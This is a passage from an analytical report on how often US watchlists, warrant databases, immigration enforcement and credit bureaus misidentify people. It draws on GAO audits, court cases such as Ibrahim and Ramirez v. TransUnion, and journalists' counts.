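TSA kept adding lists to Secure Flight, but the false positive rate still covered only the original two. In April 2010 it began screening passengers against a list of people who fitted patterns in current intelligence, whether or not they were on the watchlist. It added the Expanded Selectee List in April 2011 and another list of the first kind in 2012. A passenger wrongly matched to any of these could face a pat-down and a search of hand luggage without being counted in the false positive rate. In 2014 GAO found that TSA had no information on these errors, although it was changing the system to collect more.

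TSA had no regular measure of false negatives, the listed passengers whom Secure Flight missed. Officials told GAO that misses were difficult to measure in real time, and they are, because a missed passenger boards like everyone else. But TSA could have estimated them by running invented passengers through the system, as it had done before launch. When considering a change to the software, and only then, staff reran old passenger data under the proposed settings to look for listed people whom the system had previously caught but now missed. This method cannot find anyone whom the old settings had also missed.

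Some misses did come to TSA's attention. GAO asked for a list of those from November 2010 to July 2013, and TSA took more than six months to compile it. The list left out some of the matching errors that a review board had discussed at 16 of its 51 meetings between March 2010 and August 2013. Many entries were too vague to show whether Secure Flight had been at fault.

So an agency whose main job is to stop dangerous people from boarding aircraft had a better measure of the innocent passengers it stopped than of the listed passengers it let through. One reason is that a wrongly matched passenger turns up at the airport with identification and wants to board, so someone has to sort out the error. Another is that Congress made the launch of Secure Flight depend on how many false positives it produced.

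Without a miss rate, however, a low false positive rate could mean either that the matching is excellent or that the match threshold is so high that listed people also get through. GAO had recommended in 2009 that TSA periodically assess both rates together. After the 2014 audit, the Department of Homeland Security agreed to track known matching errors by the end of that year and to explore using test data to measure misses.

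### What complaints to the redress programme show

Since 2007 travellers who have problems at airports or borders have been able to complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. US citizens and permanent residents sent it roughly 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. The Government Accountability Office found that 289 of them, or 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom the government had mistaken for someone on it. The rest had other causes, such as random selection for extra screening.

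Of the 289 inquiries, 171 led to no change in the person's status. The government removed 88 people from the watchlist and moved nine to a less restrictive part of it. The other 21 were misidentifications.

These figures separate misidentification from listing, which many institutions do not. But not all 88 removals corrected listings that were mistaken from the start. An agency may have relied on information that later proved false, or put an innocent traveller's details into a terrorist's record. It may also have listed someone for good reason and removed them after circumstances changed. The published total does not distinguish between these cases.

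GAO's data begin in December 2021 because the programme opened a new application portal that month. It had been running for almost fifteen years by then, but officials said they had not tracked everything GAO needed earlier.

The oversight board found, according to Just Security, that about a third of the 268 Americans who were on the watchlist and sought redress in 2022 and 2023 came off it. Subtracting GAO's 21 misidentifications from its 289 inquiries also leaves 268, and 88 is about a third of that. The two reports almost certainly describe the same cases, so neither independently confirms the other.

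The board also disclosed that 40% of people initially flagged as a potential match turn out not to be the person on the list. This figure may not be comparable with the half that GAO reported in 2006, because the two percentages may start from different stages of the process, so the apparent modest improvement may not be real. True matches are rare among ordinary travellers, so most raw computer matches are likely to be wrong. A figure as low as 40% suggests that software or staff had removed many of the easy cases before the count began.

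In 2023 the government introduced a new kind of identifying information, which it has not described publicly, and extended it to the whole watchlist in 2024. The board recommended that officials assess whether the change reduces misidentifications. They could start by calculating the 40% figure in the same way for the years before and after.

Complaints cannot provide an error rate, but a comparison with Secure Flight suggests how many errors they miss. At its 2012 and 2013 error rates, and with 658 million passengers a year, Secure Flight would produce between 18,000 and 31,000 false positives at airports in 22 months. The redress programme identified 21 misidentifications in a period of about that length. The comparison is crude, because Secure Flight may have improved over the following decade and the count of 21 excludes foreign visitors. But even if the system had come to make only a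 tenth as many errors, complaints would have captured only about one in a hundred of them.

Complaints are a poor measure of how many travellers have been misidentified. Travellers usually do not know whether the watchlist caused their trouble, and most people delayed for half an hour at an airport probably don't file a complaint. Those who do are not typical of everyone affected. The number of complaints also depends on how many people have heard of the redress programme, so it can rise while errors fall.

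Dividing the 21 misidentifications by the 20,000 inquiries gives the share of complaints that involved a misidentification. That share depends heavily on how many people complained about random searches, so it does not solve the problem.

Complaints are also a poor guide to the number of mistaken listings. The 268 people who applied may have been unusually confident of their innocence or unusually badly affected, so their removal rate of a third cannot be applied to the rest of the 6,000 Americans on the watchlist. If that rate did hold for everyone, 2,000 people should come off the list.

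The cleared list does not give a reliable count of misidentified travellers either. It contained 135,094 people in February 2014, according to GAO, all of whom had sought redress and were found not to be on the No Fly, Selectee or Expanded Selectee lists. Many had probably never been mistaken for anyone, since an applicant who blamed the watchlist for a random search could also be added. The list also omits misidentified travellers who never applied for redress.

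### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

A false positive rate does not measure mistakes in the watchlist itself. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University who was using a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. Her name was on the No Fly List. She was allowed to fly home to Malaysia the next day, but the State Department then revoked her student visa.

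Ibrahim applied for redress and received a letter that did not reveal whether she had been on a list. She sued in 2006, and the case went to the appeal court twice before trial in December 2013. Evidence at the trial showed that in November 2004 an FBI agent had filled in a nomination form the opposite way from its instructions, unintentionally putting her on the No Fly List. The agent learned of the mistake when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013, almost nine years later.

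The judge, William Alsup, compared the error to a surgeon's amputation of the wrong digit. The government conceded that Ibrahim posed no threat and should never have been on the No Fly List.

Rahinah Ibrahim was listed by mistake rather than misidentified. The airport had the right person, and the name-matching worked as intended. Secure Flight did not yet exist, but it would have recorded a correct match to the No Fly List. Finding errors like this one requires going back to the original nomination and asking the person who made it what they meant to do. The oversight board confirmed that the government prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate.

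Removing a name can also leave it unclear why the person was listed. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, learned while abroad in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List. He says FBI agents offered to help take him off it if he became an informant. He sued in 2013, and in 2016 the government removed him without giving a reason, then asked the courts to dismiss the case because he was no longer listed.

An official declared that the government would not put Fikre back on the list based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was not enough to end the lawsuit, because the government might list him again if he did the same things in future. The court did not decide whether he had belonged on the list. His removal doesn't establish whether the listing was a mistake, because the government could have removed him to correct an error, in response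 to new information or to avoid a trial.

### The case for secrecy

The government generally refuses to confirm or deny that anyone is on the watchlist. It argues that people who know they are listed may change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence, and may work out how investigators found them. This is also why it can't reassure everyone it has misidentified. If every misidentified applicant received a letter saying they were not listed, an applicant who received a vaguer letter could guess that they were.

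This is a good reason not to tell some individuals their status, but a much weaker reason not to publish totals. The FBI treated the exact number of misidentifications among referrals as sensitive in 2006. Yet the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice reviewed GAO's 2014 audit of Secure Flight for sensitive material before its release, and the published version still included the false positive rate. A terrorist learns little from knowing that two passengers in 100,000 are wrongly matched. Publishing the miss rate would be riskier, because a listed person could learn the odds of getting through from it. Agencies could still measure it and share it with auditors in confidence.

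The oversight board faced the same restrictions. Just Security, whose authors have long criticised the watchlist, reports that the agencies stopped the board from publishing a kind of information they had previously let it disclose. The board could not describe the new identifying information at all, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is likely to help.

Under the present rules, a US citizen or permanent resident who has been refused boarding can learn through the redress programme that they are on the No Fly List, and sometimes why. The programme does not tell people on the Selectee List that they are on it, however often officers search them. Between December 2021 and September 2023, nine people asked why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of that period, the government had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open.

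The board recommended telling Americans that they are on the Selectee List if they have faced repeated extra screening and filed a complaint. One member, Travis LeBlanc, also wanted to offer redress to citizens of other countries, including close allies. An article in Just Security objects that the board's proposal would do nothing for people whose listing affects them outside travel, such as those who say banks have frozen their accounts.

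Security is a stronger reason for not telling people they are on the Selectee List than for withholding totals, because telling them could alert a real suspect. But someone whom officers have taken aside on every trip has probably guessed already, so confirming it may not reveal much.

### What has happened since

GAO made 24 recommendations on the watchlist in March 2025, and the agencies that commented accepted all those directed to them. By August 2025 they had carried out one, the recommendation that an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security monitor how quickly it handles redress inquiries. The other 23 remained open.

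Four of the recommendations are secret. Most of the twenty public ones concern deadlines, procedures and periodic reviews, which could help people who have waited a long time for an answer. One is for an annual review of the US citizens and permanent residents whom the National Counterterrorism Center has nominated, which might catch some mistaken listings. None of the public ones covers counting misidentifications or collecting figures on the travellers whom the agencies themselves clear, the gap that GAO found in 2006.

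The oversight board cannot press for a count either. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Watching the Watchers* that the Trump administration dismissed all three Democratic members within days of the board's watchlist report. In 2026 the board had one member, two short of the quorum it needs to act.

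## How often do warrant and immigration databases lead to the arrest of the wrong person?

Los Angeles County jails held the wrong person more than 1,480 times in the five years ending in late 2011, mostly on warrants meant for somebody else. The figure came from the sheriff's department, which makes it one of the better counts of misidentification, but there is no national equivalent. The government publishes no such count for immigration arrests. Journalists have compiled one, but most of the people on their list do not seem to have been mistaken for someone else.

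### From a warrant to an arrest

A warrant is a court's order to arrest a particular person. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sheriff Lee Baca to create task force to address wrongful jailings* (2011), officers who stop someone search for warrants using the person's name, birth date and driving licence number, and usually take fingerprints only later, at the police station.

Police can also search the FBI's National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that includes warrants. In 2003 it held more than 39 million records and served over 80,000 agencies, according to a letter from the ACLU (2003). A mistaken match can therefore lead to an arrest far from where the warrant was issued. Authorities brought a Nissan customer service supervisor from Tennessee to Los Angeles on a sex-crimes warrant for someone with a similar name.

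Many of these errors involve shared names. In November 2012 police in California stopped Mario Garcia on suspicion of drunk driving and found a 1994 drugs warrant for another Mario Garcia with the same birthday. The local news site LAist reported that the wanted man was nine inches shorter and 40 pounds heavier.

Stolen identities are harder to spot. If a suspect gives police another person's name and birth date, the court may issue the warrant in the victim's name, and any later search for the victim will produce a perfect match. The Los Angeles Times editorial *In L.A. County* (2012) describes a man whose brother had stolen his identity. He begged deputies to check his wallet, where he kept a judge's order about the warrant. In *Baker v. McCollan*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1979, a man's brother had also used his name.

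Releasing a wrongly arrested person does not fix the record. One mechanic spent nine days in jail in 1989 on another person's warrant. Twenty years later he was jailed again on the same warrant, for more than a month. As with the terrorist watchlist, the authorities could not simply delete the entry, because someone else was wanted.

Sometimes a warrant stays in a database after the court has withdrawn it, as in *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police who act on such a record arrest the person it names, so the error is closer to a mistaken listing than to a misidentification.

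### Why fingerprints don't always settle it

California gives everyone who has been arrested a nine-digit number linked to their fingerprints. Officers can compare a prisoner's number with the one on the warrant, but some warrants lack it. In the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County using cameras to combat wrongful jailings* (2012), the judge who supervised Los Angeles County's criminal courts said that clerks already included the numbers whenever they had them. Clerks may not have one if police cited the suspect without taking fingerprints.

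Even when a warrant included a number, police sometimes failed to find out why the prisoner had a different one, or none. They could have asked the state for the wanted person's fingerprints and compared them with the prisoner's. But a different number does not always mean that police have the wrong person. A San Diego Sheriff procedure warns clerks that the jail may have given two people the same document number, or that someone may have entered the case under the wrong number.

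Los Angeles jailers also doubted that the check was their job. Their priority was to hold people for court, and they had limited power to release anyone a judge had ordered detained. They added that inmates lied about their identity all the time. Some do, but fingerprints would show which ones. Donald Cook, a lawyer for more than a dozen people jailed on others' warrants, thought officials feared being blamed for releasing someone an officer had called a wanted suspect.

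IRE's *St. Louis wrongful arrests mount as fingerprint mismatches are ignored* (2013) describes a newspaper investigation that found 100 people whom police in St. Louis had arrested in error over seven years. Together they spent more than 2,000 days in jail. About a quarter were jailed more than once, one of them five times. Fifteen were jailed while the right suspect was already in custody, so a search of jail records could have exposed the mistake without fingerprints.

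A jail's fingerprint check cannot help when investigators have put the wrong person on the warrant. The Los Angeles Times' *A woman was wrongfully arrested and jailed as a fraud suspect* (2016) describes how this happened to Maria Elena Hernandez, a 62-year-old retired cleaner. An insurance fraud suspect had given a false birth date and the name Maria Hernandez, which belonged to 1,300 registered voters in the county. California's insurance department somehow mistook the retired cleaner for the suspect, although investigators had a photograph of the suspect and had interviewed her in a neighbourhood seven miles away.

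### What Los Angeles counted

Robert Faturechi and Jack Leonard, the reporters who revealed the 1,480 jailings, got the tally from the Sheriff's Department through a public records request. BarkGrowlBite's blog post *WRONGFUL INCARCERATIONS DUE TO BOTCHED IDs ARE A SHAMEFUL DISGRACE* (2011) reproduces their article. The department counted each time its jails held someone because of mistaken identity, so the mechanic could appear more than once, and the number of people may be a little lower than 1,480.

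The jail had investigated only a small fraction of the people who courts eventually ruled were the wrong suspects, so the count seems to have depended heavily on judges noticing the error. It would miss anyone cleared at the police station before reaching a county jail, and anyone who pleaded guilty to end the case.

Sheriff's officials pointed out that the victims were a tiny fraction of the 15,000 people in their jails at any time. A rough calculation supports this, assuming each victim stayed 20 days, the average in St. Louis.

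- Jailings a year: 1,480 ÷ 5 = 296
- Victims in jail on an average day: 296 × 20 ÷ 365 ≈ 16

That is about one inmate in 900. But most inmates were not there because of a disputed warrant, so including them makes the error rate look lower. To learn how often a warrant leads to the arrest of the wrong person, the department would need to divide by the number of people it booked on warrants, which the published figures do not include.

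After the story, Sheriff Lee Baca set up a task force. Some deputies began photographing people who received citations but had no identification, so that any later warrant would include a picture. The department also required deputies to use a form to compare a prisoner's details, including the fingerprint number, with those on the warrant, and required a supervisor to review the form. It planned to give deputies portable fingerprint devices by the end of 2013.

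| Period | Times county jails held the wrong person | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to 2011 | More than 1,480 | About 25 |
| January to August 2011 | 124 | 15.5 |
| January to August 2012 | 120 | 15 |
| May to July 2016 | At least 6 | 2 |

The decline began before the reforms, so they cannot explain all of it. Figures for early 2012 also reveal little about the reforms' effect, because the department didn't start its camera pilot until that September. The much lower number in 2016 suggests real improvement, but it leaves out people who paid bail before anyone discovered the error. One of them, Hernandez, got out after nearly two days, but the authorities took more than two months to realise they had arrested the wrong woman. If the earlier tallies included such people, the table overstates the decline.

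The Los Angeles Times (2005) found from sheriff's records that, in the year to June 2005, Los Angeles jails held 66 people whom courts had ordered released or prosecutors had never charged. These cases do not belong in this table because they are a different kind of error. Most came from faulty paperwork, and a fingerprint check would not reveal that a prisoner's release order had been lost.

### Counts from other cities

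Civil rights lawyers suing Denver said more than 500 people were jailed there by mistake over seven years. Some were of a different race or sex from the suspect, or decades younger, according to ABA Journal's *ACLU Says Hundreds Have Been Arrested and Jailed in Denver*. The lawyers had reason to emphasise the problem, but they also argued that missing records made their figure too low. Some victims had reportedly pleaded guilty before the authorities realised their mistake.

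Dividing the counts by the 2010 census populations gives a crude comparison.

| Place | Who produced the count | Cases per year | Per 100,000 residents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | Sheriff's Department | 296 | 3 |
| Denver | Civil rights lawyers | 71 | 12 |
| St. Louis | Newspaper | 14 | 4.5 |

Denver's police may have been more careless, or its lawyers may have searched more thoroughly. The table can't show which explanation is right. These local figures are also a poor basis for a national estimate. Applied to 330 million people, Denver's rate would mean about 40,000 wrong-person jailings a year, while the Los Angeles rate from the summer of 2016 would mean about 800.

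### The FBI's exemption from the duty of accuracy

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to treat those people fairly. In March 2003 the Justice Department exempted the FBI's national crime database from that duty. In the proposed rule, *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2003), the department justified the exemption as a way to "avoid interference with law enforcement functions".

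The usual argument for such exemptions is that investigators cannot know in advance which information will prove accurate or relevant. This makes sense for a tip about a suspected gang member but is much less convincing for a warrant, which a court either has or has not issued and can withdraw. The FBI does have difficulty keeping warrant records accurate, since most warrants come from local courts it does not control. Still, the ACLU objected that the FBI had run the database under the accuracy requirement for decades.

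The exemption still appears to be in force. The department proposed renewing it in 2019. EPIC, a privacy group that had brought together nearly 90 organisations in 2003 to press for accurate records, asked the FBI to withdraw the plan and warned that inaccuracy and misuse would increase (EPIC, 2019). The department finalised the exemptions without changes in *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2020).

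Nobody has shown how many wrongful arrests the exemption caused. Wrong-person jailings in Los Angeles fell during years when it was in force, so local practice evidently matters a good deal. An accuracy duty would do little for someone who shares a name with a fugitive, because the warrant may be accurate. It could do more about warrants that lack a fingerprint number or that a court has withdrawn. Even then, it would not require anyone to count the people arrested because of inaccurate records.

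### What immigration agencies knew in 2021

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can arrest and deport foreigners who are in the United States unlawfully, but it cannot use these powers on citizens. GAO's *Immigration Enforcement* (2021) found that ICE had used them on some people who were probably citizens, and that ICE did not know how often it had done so.

| ICE action, October 2014 to March 2020 | Potential US citizens |
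|---|---|
| Arrests | 674 |
| Detentions | 121 |
| Removals from the country | 70 |
| Requests that a jail or police force hold someone for ICE | At least 895 |

ICE cancelled about 74% of the requests in the last row. The arrests, detentions and removals together made up less than 1% of the agency's enforcement actions.

GAO could find only cases in which an officer had at some point entered "United States" in the database fields for citizenship or country of birth. ICE's rules did not require officers to update the citizenship field when they found evidence that a person might be a citizen. Officers who noticed these possible errors recorded their decisions in a paper file and a memorandum, and perhaps in a comments section that could run to several pages, but often without a label that a computer could count.

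ICE officials told GAO that Congress had not required them to collect the data, and that rewriting the policy would be an administrative burden. They agreed, however, that an updated field would help them spot trends and training needs. It would also protect the person concerned, since the next officer to look up the record might miss a note in the comments.

GAO's published totals combine misidentifications with cases in which officers knew who a person was but got their citizenship wrong, so the totals do not show how often misidentification occurs. A misidentification happens when, for example, an officer attaches a foreigner's file to a citizen with the same name. Officers can also get citizenship wrong because it can depend on where a person's parents were born and how long they lived in the US, and some people do not know that they are citizens. The border agency's data were even less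 useful, because they did not show whether officers had acted against citizens on immigration charges or for some other reason.

ICE later accepted both of GAO's recommendations. It corrected its training materials in 2022, and by February 2025 it had clarified how officers should record evidence of citizenship and sent them a reminder. GAO then closed the case, concluding that the changes should allow ICE to count these encounters. That conclusion does not establish whether officers fill in the field or whether anyone adds up the entries.

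### Citizens detained in 2025 and 2026

The news organisation ProPublica said it began its own count because the government did not track how often immigration agents held citizens. This appears to conflict with GAO's conclusion, but they could both be right if ICE has a procedure for recording the cases and has never compiled them. ICE and the border agency both refused to give ProPublica figures on citizens detained by mistake.

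By October 2025, ProPublica reporters had found more than 170 cases of U.S. citizens detained by immigration agents. A year later, ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained* reported 519 cases from 20 January 2025 to 21 October 2026. The reporters searched social media, court records and local news, and required at least two sources for each case, according to ProPublica's *Search More Than 500 Cases of U.S. Citizens Detained by Immigration Agents*.

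Agents accused more than 300 of the 519 of assaulting or obstructing them. Fewer than half of those accused faced federal charges, and courts or prosecutors dropped many of the cases. Such arrests may be unlawful, but the agents generally meant to arrest the person in front of them. Agents held more than a hundred others, nearly all of them people of color, after questioning their citizenship.

Leonardo Garcia Venegas, a construction worker in Alabama, belongs to this second group. Agents detained him twice in 2025 and dismissed his REAL ID, a licence that Alabama issues only to people lawfully in the country, as a fake. *Why Have Immigration Agents Detained This American Citizen Three Times?* (Foy, 2026) reports that they followed him home and detained him again in May 2026. The agents were wrong about his status, but there is no sign that they mistook him for someone else.

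A clearer case of misidentification occurred in Evanston, Illinois, on 20 September 2026, when ICE agents detained a man who matched the description of somebody they were looking for. Bragg (2026) reported in *ICE mistakenly targets US citizen who was left injured on the ground* that local police found him injured on the ground. The Department of Homeland Security maintained that he had disobeyed lawful commands and that agents had held him only until he identified himself.

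The case of a woman in Key Largo, Florida, is harder to classify. The third time agents detained her, she was driving a car registered to her partner, an immigrant. If they stopped her because they expected to find him, they first connected her to another person's record. If they then saw she was not him but held her because they doubted her own status, the rest of the detention was a different error. ProPublica's published breakdown has no category for misidentification, so someone would have to read all 519 cases to count the misidentifications.

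The government denies there is a pattern to count. A Homeland Security spokesperson told ProPublica in 2025 that agents "don't arrest US citizens for immigration enforcement". The week of Garcia Venegas's third detention, a senior immigration official told a conference that agents had arrested a citizen they mistook for an illegal immigrant "zero times". The first statement may depend partly on definitions, since it leaves out arrests for obstruction and perhaps detentions that agents do not call arrests. The second is hard to reconcile with the documented cases.

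ProPublica's list is almost certainly too short, and GAO's older figures give a rough idea of by how much. ICE's incomplete records showed roughly 120 arrests of potential citizens per year before April 2020. ProPublica found about 60 people per year whom agents held after questioning their citizenship, during a much larger campaign of street sweeps. The two figures cover different agencies and kinds of detention, and some of GAO's potential citizens may not have been citizens. Even so, the government's files probably contain many cases that never reached a newspaper or a court.

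House Oversight Democrats (2026) compiled a dashboard that listed 509 potentially unlawful arrests or detentions by April 2026. This total is close to ProPublica's 519 but does not corroborate it, because the dashboard includes non-citizens, forced entries into homes and stops based on racial profiling.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents now also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan the face of someone they encounter and compare it with several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used the app in Minnesota in early 2026, during an operation that led to about 4,000 arrests by the city of Minneapolis's estimate. Dividing the app's errors by the number of arrests would not give its error rate, because agents could scan people without arresting them and arrest people without scanning them.

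The app's rate of false matches is not public. A false match could attach a deportation order to a citizen. If the app found no match, an agent could also take that as evidence that the person had no right to be in the country, but that would not be a misidentification.

ICE has planned to give local police a facial recognition app that checks immigration status. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could receive it. Someone would then have to combine the mistakes from every agency to get a total count.

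ICE could measure some of the errors fairly easily. For each person agents detain after a scan, it could compare the name the app returned with the identity that fingerprints later establish. The share of mismatches would be an error rate for people in custody, though not for those agents scanned and let go.

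## How do credit bureaus mix people up, and what do their figures leave out?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires American credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when they report on someone, whereas the Justice Department exempted the FBI's crime database from a duty of accuracy. People can see their credit files, dispute what is in them, complain to a federal agency and sue. Even so, no published figure shows how often the bureaus confuse one person with another.

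### How two people end up in one file

The three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records from banks, card companies, courts and debt collectors. Each record includes identifying details, typically a name, an address and a Social Security number. Software compares these details with the bureau's existing files, then adds the record to the closest file or opens a new one. When a lender asks for a report, the software matches the applicant's details against the files. A mistake at either step can put one person's debts on another's report.

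Bureaus accept partial matches because people move house or change their surname, and clerks mistype numbers. If every detail had to agree, the software would split one borrower's history across several files, and a lender might receive the one without the missed payments. Lenders pay for the reports, and they usually stand to lose more when a report omits a debt than when it includes someone else's.

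In this invented example, a bureau adds a record to a file if the surname is the same, the first name is similar, and at least seven of the nine digits of the identity number match.

| | Anna's file | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Anna R. Morales | Ana Morales |
| Identity number | 900-41-7236 | 900-41-7263 |
| Year of birth | 1984 | Not supplied |
| Address | Elm Street, Dayton | Oak Street, Toledo |
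| Account | Credit card, paid on time | Car loan, in default |

Only the last two digits differ, so the software puts Ana's car loan in Anna's file and saves Oak Street as a former address of Anna's. The next month a shop reports Ana's unpaid store card. This record now matches Anna's file on address too, so it might pass even a stricter rule. Anna has a mixed file, and each wrong record makes the next one more likely. Ana may have a better credit score than she should, and so no reason to complain.

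Two people with similar names and nearly identical numbers may sound like a freak coincidence, but in a large database it isn't. The number of nine-digit numbers that differ from Anna's in no more than two places is:

- 1 + (9 × 9) + (36 × 81) = 2,998

If 200 million people had numbers spread evenly over the billion possibilities, about 600 of them would have numbers this close to Anna's. If one person in 10,000 had a name similar to hers, she would have a 6% chance of a near-double, someone with both a similar name and a similar number. About 20,000 people would have names like Anna's, and about 1,200 of them would have a near-double. Real numbers are not spread evenly, because until 2011 they partly reflected where and when the government issued them. Siblings registered together could therefore have the same surname and almost the same number.

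A birth date would separate most of these pairs, but only if the lender supplies it and the software uses it. A TransUnion manager testified that the company asked lenders for birth dates but did not require them for most products, according to the *Joint Appendix* (2021), a collection of trial documents from a lawsuit against the company.

### What the Federal Trade Commission measured

The best evidence on errors in credit reports comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, completed in December 2012. Researchers recruited 1,001 people from a random sample of consumers with credit files and helped them check 2,968 reports from the three bureaus. If a participant found a possible error that could affect their credit, the researchers had the score recalculated without it. The participant then disputed the error, and the researchers obtained a new report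 to see what the bureau had changed.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one report | 21% |
| At least one credit score changed | 13% |
| Score rose enough to put them in a lower-risk group | 5% |

This design avoids a weakness of complaint figures, since the researchers looked for errors among people who had no particular reason to suspect one. But it still depends on the bureaus to confirm each error. Bureaus must delete any entry they cannot verify in time, so some of the deleted entries may have been correct. The bureaus may also have wrongly rejected other disputes.

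In a follow-up study published in 2015, the Commission surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Thirty-seven now accepted that the information was correct, while 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong, though half of those 84 planned to drop their disputes.

The headline results do not separate misidentifications from other errors. A payment wrongly marked late and a stranger's car loan each count as an error. If a tenth of the people whose reports changed had a mixed file, that would be about 2% of consumers, or 4 million in a population of 200 million. If a hundredth did, it would be about 400,000. The study was large enough to tell these shares apart, but only if someone had labeled the cause of each error.

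No later study has repeated the Commission's design on a similar scale. In a 2024 project by the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, 44% of participants found at least one error in their reports. They were volunteers, who may have signed up because they suspected a problem, and nobody checked the reported errors by disputing them.

### Sergio Ramirez and the Treasury's list

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car with his wife. After running a credit check, the salesman told him the dealership would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. The Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), describes what happened.

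The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people Americans may not do business with, including terrorists and drug traffickers. This list is separate from the terrorist watchlist. Lenders risk heavy penalties if they deal with anyone on it, and in 2002 TransUnion began selling them an alert that would appear on an applicant's credit report. Ramirez's report carried alerts for two listed men, one linked to Mexico and the other to Colombia.

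This was a misidentification but not a mixed file. TransUnion used several details to find Ramirez's credit history, but only his name to search the Treasury list. Accuity's software reported a match if any two names agreed, in either order, even if the listed men had other surnames as well. On the same day, the dealership's own search of the list found no match, and an Experian report also showed no match.

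TransUnion had already lost a case over the same product. In 2005 a car dealer received a report linking Sandra Cortez, who lived in Colorado, to a Colombian woman named Sandra Cortes Quintero. Cortez spent hours at the dealership, and TransUnion then repeatedly told her that her report had no alert on it. In 2007 a jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000.

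TransUnion argued that the alerts fell outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act because Accuity stored the list separately. The appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this argument in August 2010 and pointed out that TransUnion could have compared birth dates.

| Person | Born | Person on the Treasury list | Born | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra Cortez | 1944 | Sandra Cortes Quintero | 1971 | 27 years |
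| Sergio Ramirez | 1976 | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | 1951 | 25 years |
| Sergio Ramirez | 1976 | Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera | 1964 | 12 years |

After the ruling, TransUnion changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match", which took its programmers two days. It also began telling people about the alerts, but confusingly. When Ramirez asked for his file, the company sent him a credit report with the alert removed. In a separate letter the next day, it told him he was a potential match to the Treasury list.

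Three weeks earlier, the company had told the Treasury that these notices explained how to have an alert blocked, but the letter to Ramirez gave only a telephone number and address for questions. He cancelled a family holiday abroad and, on a lawyer's advice, wrote to TransUnion asking it to take him off the list. The company removed the alert within a week.

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had received such a letter between January and July 2011, 8,185 people including himself. In 2017 a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the law by failing to use reasonable procedures for accuracy, leaving the alerts out of the reports it sent to consumers, and omitting a summary of their rights from the letters. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit upheld the findings but reduced the punitive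 damages to $3,936.88 each, which brought the total to about $40 million.

### What TransUnion knew about its false alerts

Treasury officials warned TransUnion at a meeting in 2007 and in writing in 2008. In October 2010 they wrote again that they were still hearing from people the alerts had harmed, and that a product without "rudimentary checks" could cause more confusion than clarity.

TransUnion replied in February 2011 that fewer than 0.5% of its searches produced a potential match. An internal email three days later gave similar rates for the searches the company ran when people asked for their own files (0.4% online and 0.6% by post). According to the email, staff were "watching the OFAC hit-rate very closely".

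These figures are the percentage of searches that produced an alert, so they don't measure how many alerts were wrong. The Ninth Circuit wrote that software changes had cut the "false-positive rate" from about 5% to 0.5%, but the 0.5% looks like the company's figure for searches that produced an alert.

TransUnion could not show that a single alert had identified someone who was really on the list. Testimony at the trial suggests why true matches would be so rare. A sanctions lawyer said the list had more than 6,000 names, of which at most 2%, or about 120, were American citizens, residents or companies. Even if all 120 were people and all had been among the 8,185 who received letters, more than 98% of the letters would have gone to the wrong person.

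In 2011 the company's staff sorted alerts from February to June of that year into "potential candidates" and "false positives", looking for patterns that could improve the software. They at first advised against using birth dates, because any such rule would also remove some potential candidates. After a meeting with the company's lawyers in July, they began to count an alert as false if the two birth dates were more than ten years apart.

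By that standard, all three matches in the table above were false. The staff proposed building the rule into the software, but TransUnion was still matching by name alone in December 2013, according to testimony in the *Joint Appendix*.

The 2011 exercise came close to counting misidentifications. It labelled the probable errors in a defined set of alerts, so it could produce a rate. But a "potential candidate" was only someone whose details resembled a listed person's. To find out how many really were on the list, someone would have had to follow up each case with the lender or the applicant.

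TransUnion argued that the alert was only the start of a check. The Treasury's guidance was that lenders should compare a possible match with everything they knew about the customer, and TransUnion's contracts forbade them to refuse credit because of an alert alone. Each alert included the listed person's full entry, so a salesman who read it could have seen that the birth dates differed. Lenders had also told the company that their auditors wanted more potential matches, and a bank regulator within the Treasury had objected when TransUnion stopped treating nicknames such as Bob as a match for Robert.

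Those are good reasons to flag people when in doubt, but not to ignore a birth date already in the applicant's file. The sanctions lawyer testified that he advised clients to use at least two identifying details. He also testified that he had seen institutions refuse business to anyone the software flagged. A lender can lose far more by dealing with one person on the list than by turning away an innocent customer, so some will not bother to check a second detail.

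### Why only 1,853 people could sue

TransUnion appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that most of the 8,185 people had suffered no harm. Lenders had requested reports on only 1,853 of them during the seven months the case covered. As far as the evidence showed, no lender saw the alerts on the other 6,332.

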